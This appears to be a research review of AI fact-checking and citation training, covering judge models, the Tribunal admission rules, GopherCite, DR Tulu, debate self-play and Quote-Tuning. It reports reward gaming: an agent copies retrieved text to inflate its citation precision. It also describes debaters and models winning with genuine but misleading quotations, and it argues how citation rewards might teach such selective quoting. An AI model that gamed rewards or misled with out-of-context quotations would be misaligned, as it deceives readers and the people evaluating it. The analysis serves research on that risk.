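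Two of the judges often detected the conflict when asked about it directly. In a separate conversation, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence and asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, with quotations, for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On claims they had correctly judged one-sided, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges' answers were too unreliable to be informative.

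Making the judge list the evidence on each side before it decides lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's rate from 29% to 18%, but raised the share of one-sided claims that the model wrongly called conflicting from 9% to 20%. The change removed 17 errors and added 11. gpt-oss-120b improved without this increase, and Mistral Small 4 did not improve.

Voting has a similar drawback. In nearly half of the older panel's errors, one of the three models had voted "conflicting" and been outvoted by the other two. Letting a single "conflicting" vote block a one-sided verdict cut the panel's error rate from 19% to 10%, but it also lowered accuracy on claims that really were one-sided from 78% to 67%.

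The judge models also picked a side on many claims for which the evidence was insufficient. On a second, artificial dataset, three of the four did so more often than on claims with conflicting evidence. Verdicts can also change with the company running the model. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120b gave a different verdict on 22% of claims when a different provider served it.

All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which may be unreliable. When two people reviewed 20 claims for Xu, they agreed on only ten, and they never agreed that a claim's conflict should stand. Some of the judges' errors may therefore be reasonable readings of the evidence. But better labels won't fix a judge that quotes evidence on both sides and then reports only one side.

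### Admission rules for findings

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026) describes a fact-checking system, called a Tribunal, that leaves less of the decision to the judge. Models propose findings, and a finding counts only if it passes a fixed set of tests.

1. An advocate and a challenger read the claim and the passages separately. Each proposes findings, and a finding consists of exact quotations and a statement that they support or refute the claim.
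2. A program drops every quotation that doesn't occur as one unbroken string in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor model reads the claim, the passages and the surviving quotations. It doesn't know who proposed a finding or what the proposer thinks it shows. It decides whether the quotations show the claim to be true, show it to be false or do neither.
4. The auditor must also confirm that it has checked the context, that the quotations address the whole claim, and that they concern the same people, quantities and period.
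5. The program admits the finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's, the auditor has given every confirmation, and no further rule about numbers or inference blocks it.
6. The program derives the verdict. If every admitted finding points the same way, it issues that verdict, and if none survives, the system abstains.

Hiding the proposer's opinion from the auditor is a good idea, because a model that has seen the expected answer tends to drift towards it. The auditor's confirmations are the weak point. A program can verify the quotation, but for context and coverage it can verify only that the auditor marked them as confirmed. GPT-5's invented statements about legal pages suggest that such confirmations may be weak evidence.

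The researchers tested the system on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each claim came with the annotators' evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims. The results below come from runs that used a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters in every role.

| Method | Correct verdicts of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five readings by the same judge | 196 | 18,678 |
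| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| One judge, overruled by the Tribunal when it reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the single judge. It was right in 78% of the cases it decided, compared with 75% for the judge, but it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had got right. Combining the two did better than the judge alone by three percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 6. The combination corrected 16 of the judge's verdicts and made seven correct ones wrong. Asking the same judge five times did just as well with slightly less computation.

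The combination helped a larger Qwen model more, raising its score from 156 to as much as 186. This only matched the score of the small judge alone, because the larger model had abstained so often.

In the small-model version, the program's rules admitted 208 of the 388 findings that the models proposed (54%). The admission rate was between 48% and 58% in all six versions of the system. The auditor judged that 129 of the 180 rejected findings showed nothing either way and that 27 showed the opposite of what the proposer had stated. It agreed with the proposer on the other 24, but a rule blocked them.

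Some of the rejected findings were correct. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but three pieces of evidence put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the judge models the researchers tested got this right. Every version of the Tribunal abstained, however, because a rule required the claim to include the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim gave none.

The rules also accept bad findings. In another test, the researchers removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The small-model Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. One of those claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned "a prank website called React 365", and both proposers quoted it exactly as a refutation. The auditor agreed and confirmed the context and the coverage, so the program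 declared the claim refuted.

A larger auditor avoided that mistake and reached only 25 verdicts without the proper evidence. It was also stricter when the evidence was present, admitting 68 supporting findings from the same proposers, compared with the small auditor's 106. Outcomes depended more on the auditor than on the proposing models. Using an auditor from a different model family didn't make its mistakes more independent. The researchers therefore suggest choosing an auditor by how it judges similar evidence, not by its size or maker.

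The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the admission rules, since every version of the Tribunal used them. The Tribunal also had almost no way to report cherry-picking, because it could call the evidence conflicting only if the auditor admitted findings on both sides. That happened in two of 958 verdicts, and no version got any of the 45 conflicting claims right.

The Tribunal produces a record that a person can inspect, but nobody has yet checked whether the findings in these records justify their verdicts. In an earlier trial, the system corrected three of the judge's verdicts, but two of the corrections rested on bad reasoning.

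### Readers who look and readers who don't

People who check citations for a living can detect unsupportive ones well. To check the corrupted legal citations, *Is this Citation on Point?* had three legal analysts judge 23 citations from each dataset without knowing which had been altered. On average, they gave the expected answer for 88% of the citations in court opinions and 84% of those in briefs. The samples are small and the scores aren't directly comparable with the models', but the analysts seem to have had much less trouble with the wrong pages than the models did.

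They also had the page in front of them and instructions to read it, unlike someone using a chatbot. Yifan Ding, Matthew Facciani and colleagues studied ordinary chatbot use in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). People asked questions and received a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. The researchers recorded whether people opened the citations and how much they said they trusted the answer.

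People trusted an answer more when it had citations, even random ones. Those who opened the citations trusted the answer less than those who didn't. So a citation can make an answer more convincing simply by being there, and this effect seems to depend partly on readers not opening it.

The result about opening citations is harder to interpret because the researchers assigned the citations but let people choose whether to open them. Somebody who already doubts an answer is more likely to check it, so the people who opened citations may have trusted the answers less before they clicked. The experiment also measured how much people trusted the answers, not whether they could tell good answers from bad ones.

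A quotation should protect against random citations better than a link does, because readers can see at once when a quoted sentence is irrelevant to the claim. It offers less protection when the sentence is on topic but supports only half the claim. An inattentive reader can easily miss that the other half is unsupported, and inattention was a common cause of judges' mistakes in the debate experiments.

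In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), Pranav Venkit and colleagues had 21 people compare AI systems that cite their sources with ordinary search engines, and listed 16 shortcomings of the AI systems. The study helps identify what bothers people, but it can't show how much a citation changes what they believe, because it had so few participants and didn't compare answers with and without citations.

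*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* summarises two further experiments on explanations by language models. Si and colleagues (2024) found that readers did worse with a convincing but wrong explanation than with no help, and that retrieved passages were a safer aid. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that a model's fact checks didn't make readers better at telling true headlines from false ones, and that even an "unsure" answer from the model affected what readers believed.

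Quotations may not be as safe as retrieved passages were, because a model may choose them to defend its own claim, whereas a search engine doesn't choose passages to defend an answer. A reader who gets one quotation and a fluent explanation of it is probably somewhere between the two conditions that Si and colleagues compared.

### Whether a "verified" mark makes readers careless

None of these experiments tests a "verified" mark. The debates come closest, because labels showed judges which quotations were genuine. But the human judges always had these labels, so their results can't show whether the labels affected their judgments.

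The verification mark could plausibly do harm. If random citations raise trust, an official-looking tick may raise it further, and readers who believe somebody has already checked the quotation have less reason to open the source. The mark could also plausibly help, because confirming that a sentence is in a guideline takes time, which readers could instead spend on the sentences around it. I would not guess which effect is larger from studies that didn't test the mark.

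## Training models to quote

Judge models and readers examine a quotation after a model has chosen it, but training can change which quotations the model chooses. A developer gives each of the model's answers a score, called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns about quoting depends on what the reward measures.

The invented drug report attributes the claim that "the drug is safe for all adults" to critics and rejects it. A model that quotes those words as evidence of safety would get full marks from a reward for *occurrence*, because the words are in the report. It would probably also do well under a reward for *support* if the raters see only the quotation. Under a reward for winning a judge's *verdict*, the result may depend on whether an opponent quotes the rest of the sentence.

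### GopherCite and the raters

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on people's ratings of support. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and shows the model text from the results. The model writes an answer, then a page title, then a quotation from that page, with fixed symbols around each part. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the retrieved text, $a$ the answer and $e$ the quotation, the probability of a response is

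$$P(a,e\mid x,c)=P(a\mid x,c)\,P(e\mid a,x,c).$$

The model therefore picks its quotation to go with an answer it has already written. Menick and colleagues don't claim that the quotation reflects why the model gave the answer, so citation faithfulness remains an open question.

While the model writes a quotation, the program can restrict its output to exact text from the named page. Even without this restriction, the model copied text perfectly about 75% of the time after its first round of training. With the restriction, every quotation passes a quotation check, so the reward has to depend on other differences between answers. The training had five steps.

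1. The researchers showed the original Gopher model a few worked examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Paid raters' judgements narrowed these down to about 5,000 good ones.
2. They trained the model briefly to imitate the good answers.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers to the same question. A smaller *reward model* learned from 33,242 of these pairs to predict which answer raters would prefer and whether they would accept it.
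4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, made the large model more likely to write answers that the reward model scored highly.
5. The researchers collected ratings of the new answers and repeated the process.

Raters accepted an answer if it was both plausible and supported. "Plausible" meant that it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. "Supported" meant that the quotation and page title were enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters were supposed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or if they needed more information.

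The finished system can also write many candidate answers and show the user the one the reward model scores highest. The table shows the share of answers that raters accepted on 115 factual questions. For the first four rows, the researchers paired a known correct answer with text from the relevant Wikipedia article.

| Answer and quotation | Supported and plausible |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, random sentence | 3.5% |
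| Correct answer, first sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Correct answer, sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
| Correct answer, passage chosen by a human annotator | 83.5% |
| GopherCite after imitation training, first answer | 50.4% |
| GopherCite after imitation training, best of 64 answers | 80.0% |

All the quotations in the first four rows are real, but the share that raters accepted ranges from 3.5% to 83.5%. GopherCite's best result is close to the human annotators' result, given margins of error of about six points on each.

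On 121 questions that called for an explanation, raters accepted 67% of GopherCite's answers when the system was trained with reinforcement learning and gave the best of 16 candidate answers. Letting it decline the 30% of questions on which it scored worst raised the acceptance rate to over 80% for explanations and over 90% for factual questions.

Neither the raters nor the reward model was shown the page the quotation came from. Menick and colleagues deliberately gave the reward model the same information as a user, so the reward can't penalise a quotation for leaving out context. The 80% figure also doesn't measure how many of the answers would still seem supported to someone who had read the page.

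### Supported and false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations found 59.3% supported and plausible. When raters instead compared the answers alone with the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore rated supported and plausible but not truthful.

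When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a sentence that gives this as the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers, although the quotations and page titles are enough to show that the first is an advertising line and the second is fiction. The raters' instructions were to reject answers they knew were false, and their comments suggest they noticed the problem.

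The requirement to quote made these questions harder. Few pages mention that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that gives the true answer may have nothing to quote. But many articles debunk the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, and GopherCite answered that question correctly. The original Gopher model, which did not have to quote, was truthful more often (31.0%) but also gave more uninformative answers.

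In one of the simpler failures, GopherCite was asked what date the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". It answered Saturday 17th March, 1977, and quoted lyrics that mention the pubs but no date. Raters marked this answer as plausible but unsupported.

### Research agents and citation rewards

A research agent searches for sources over several steps and writes a long report. Training rewarded the search agents in the planting test mainly for correct final answers, which gave them little direct reason to cite well. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters that cites specific snippets of text. They rewarded it for citations that support its claims, as well as for format and search.

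Most of the reward came from written criteria called *rubrics*. For each question, a language model wrote initial criteria from search results. During training, it also compared several of the agent's answers and wrote new criteria, including ones that penalised bad habits. A judge model scored each answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. A program then kept the criteria on which the answers differed most, since the agent can't learn from a criterion that every answer meets.

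One bad habit Shao and colleagues mention is copying retrieved text word for word to maximise citation precision, which ALCE also had to guard against. The agent exploits the reward by quoting too much rather than by quoting misleadingly.

The citation reward seems to have made little difference to overall results. The researchers split one training run in two, with the reward in only one branch, and performance was comparable. They attribute the agent's improvement mainly to the rubrics. On a benchmark of scientific questions that also scores citations, the agent improved from 72.3 before reinforcement learning to 88.3 after it.

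### Training to win a debate

Rubrics and ratings penalise selective quotation only if someone notices what is missing. Menick and colleagues therefore suggested adding an adversary that quotes evidence against the claim. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models with such an opponent in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read, and marked which of the debaters' quotations were verified.

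The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, because the original version sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time. After learning from existing transcripts, the debater practised against itself. At each of its turns, the program generated two alternative speeches, $y_0$ and $y_1$, and continued the debate from each. It then recorded the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side, $r_0$ or $r_1$. Training aimed to make the model prefer the first speech with probability

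$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(r_0-r_1)}}.$$

If one speech left the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the target was $1/(1+e^{-1.4})\approx 0.80$. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a speech that misled the judge earned as much as an equally convincing honest one.

The judge nevertheless became 4 percentage points more accurate during debate training. Training consultants with the same method increased how often the judge sided with them from 36% to about 50% of the time, but did not make the judge more accurate.

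Fully trained debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than their speeches before debate training. Consultants used 70% fewer quotations after training, though Arnesen and colleagues call this trend barely significant. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in their first. The researchers suggest that an unsupported assertion looks worse next to an opponent's evidence, which would explain why only debaters learned to quote more.

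The study counted the quoted words but didn't assess whether the quotations were misleading. In one transcript, two trained debaters argue about whether a family is travelling to colonise planets as missionaries or to make money. To show that money is the motive, one of them quotes the grandfather's complaint that the "'23 models" were never any good. The quotation is genuine but gives almost no evidence of why the family is travelling. The gain in accuracy suggests that the extra quotations helped the judge overall, or at least did no harm.

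Most of the advantage of debate came from showing the judge evidence for both answers. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates, 75% when it read two consultants' speeches side by side, and 68% with a single consultant. The opponent doesn't seem to have helped mainly by exposing bad quotations, since verdicts were equally accurate in debates where each side spoke only once and so couldn't answer the other.

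Anthropic had tried a similar approach in 2023 with Claude 2. Each debater made one argument without seeing the other's, and a program labelled the quotations as verified or unverified. Training made the debaters more persuasive, but they quoted about as much as before. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Anthropic was also training the judge on the correct answers. When the judge was held fixed, more persuasive debaters didn't clearly make it more accurate.

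One of those debates shows how a quotation check can favour the wrong side. The question was whether a character took his companion to a time machine factory or a prison. The debater who wrongly argued for the factory quoted real passages about a company called Time, Incorporated, and they all passed the check. The other debater's best evidence was a passage in which the characters' vehicle goes through a barred door, but the judge saw it marked as unverified because even a harmless copying error made a quotation fail.

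### Rewarding overlap with Wikipedia

None of these rewards tests only whether the quoted words occur in a source. *Verifiable by Design* comes much closer with Quote-Tuning, which uses the graded overlap score from the first section. The model answers from memory, without retrieved documents.

1. A model writes several answers to each question in a set of 20,000.
2. A program scores each answer's overlap with Wikipedia.
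3. It selects two answers of similar length, one with a clearly higher score than the other.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the other.

Nobody checks whether the preferred answer is true. For Llama 2 7B, the average overlap on new questions of the same kind rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, a relative increase of 56%. The "up to 130%" in the paper's abstract comes from a different task, continuing the opening of a Wikipedia article, where the overlap rose from 25.7% to 59.2%.

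On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative also rose, from 46.6% to 51.5%, according to language models trained to grade them. The share that were informative fell slightly, from 92.0% to 89.5%, so part of the gain in truthfulness may come from a greater tendency to decline to answer. The researchers credit the improvement to Wikipedia's reliability. When asked who had won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award most often, the original model wrongly named LeBron James. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six awards.

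These results don't show whether quotations support claims. The overlapping text has no quotation marks or citation, and it is part of the answer, so there is no separate claim for it to support. The researchers compared the answers with reference answers and measured their fluency, but left evaluating the completeness and usefulness of the quoted text to later work.

The score can also be high for a false statement. Suppose a model joins the first 100 characters of one Wikipedia sentence to the last 100 of another, so that the result credits one player with another's record. The new sentence has $200-25+1=176$ sequences of 25 characters, and only the 24 that cross the join need be missing from Wikipedia. Its score would be at least

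$$\frac{176-24}{176}\approx 86\%.$$

That is far above the trained model's average. The TruthfulQA results suggest such splices didn't dominate its answers, but the training reward wouldn't have discouraged them.

### Whether an occurrence reward favours misleading quotations

Suppose instead that a model writes a claim and a separate quotation, and earns a reward whenever the quotation passes a check. The argument that this would encourage misleading quotations depends on five premises.

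1. Sources contain many passages that would pass the check without supporting the claim.
2. The reward is the same for those passages as for supportive ones.
3. Training makes the model better at earning the reward.
4. The model also gains something by making claims that its sources don't support.
5. When it can't find a supportive passage, it keeps the claim and quotes something that appears to support it.

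The first premise has experimental support from GopherCite's evaluation, in which raters accepted only 3.5% of correct answers when the quotation was a random sentence from the right article. The second is true by definition, because the check doesn't take the claim into account. Quote-Tuning supports the third, though it rewarded overlap in the answer, not a separate quotation.

Those three premises show only that the reward neither favors nor penalizes misleading quotations. A model could get it just as easily with an honest quotation or an irrelevant one. The easiest strategy might be to copy a sentence from the source as the claim and then quote it, which would be dull but accurate. Shao and colleagues describe similar copying.

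The fourth premise depends on the rest of the training. Rewarding a model only for quotations that occur in the source doesn't encourage the model to make unsupported claims, but a real product also has to satisfy people who want confident, complete answers. In debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges became less accurate when the researchers selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness. The researchers did not retrain the model for this, and they had assigned half the consultants a wrong answer, so applying the result to a model trained to produce quotations that occur in the source is an inference.

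The last premise is also an inference, and the size of the effect depends on it. Imagine a model that makes 100 unsupported claims, 60 with invented quotations and 40 with real but misleading ones. Training against a quotation check removes the inventions. If the model replaces a share $s$ of them with misleading real quotations and drops the other claims, the number of misleading verified quotations becomes

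$$40+60s.$$

With $s=0$, the number stays at 40, and the reader is better off because 60 bad claims are gone. With $s=1$, the number rises to 100, and all 100 carry a "verified" label.

A replacement also has to look convincing to mislead anyone, since a reader who sees that a quotation is irrelevant won't be misled by it. Before training Gopher on ratings, Menick and colleagues gave it a few examples, forced it to quote exactly and asked it the questions that called for explanations. Raters accepted only 20.7% of its answers. Forcing it to quote exactly was evidently not enough to make it choose convincing quotations.

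Rewarding a model for quotations that appear to support its claims could teach it to choose convincing ones. If the quotations must also be exact, the reward favours any passage that satisfies a rater who can't see the page, whether the passage is fair or out of context. GopherCite combined this reward with exact quotation, so it may come closer than Quote-Tuning to training a model to mislead with real quotations. But its raters couldn't have recognised most quotations taken out of context, so their ratings don't show whether the model learned to produce them.

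Measuring $s$ would require training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with an occurrence reward and one without. Some of the questions should have no answer in the sources, as in Al Ameen's study, so that the model has to choose between dropping a claim and finding something to quote. Raters would judge each quotation alone, then again after reading the source. A quotation would count as misleading if it seemed supportive at first but not after the rater read the source. *Verifiable by Design* rewarded occurrence but didn't measure support. The GopherCite study did measure support, but showed raters only the quotation and the page title.
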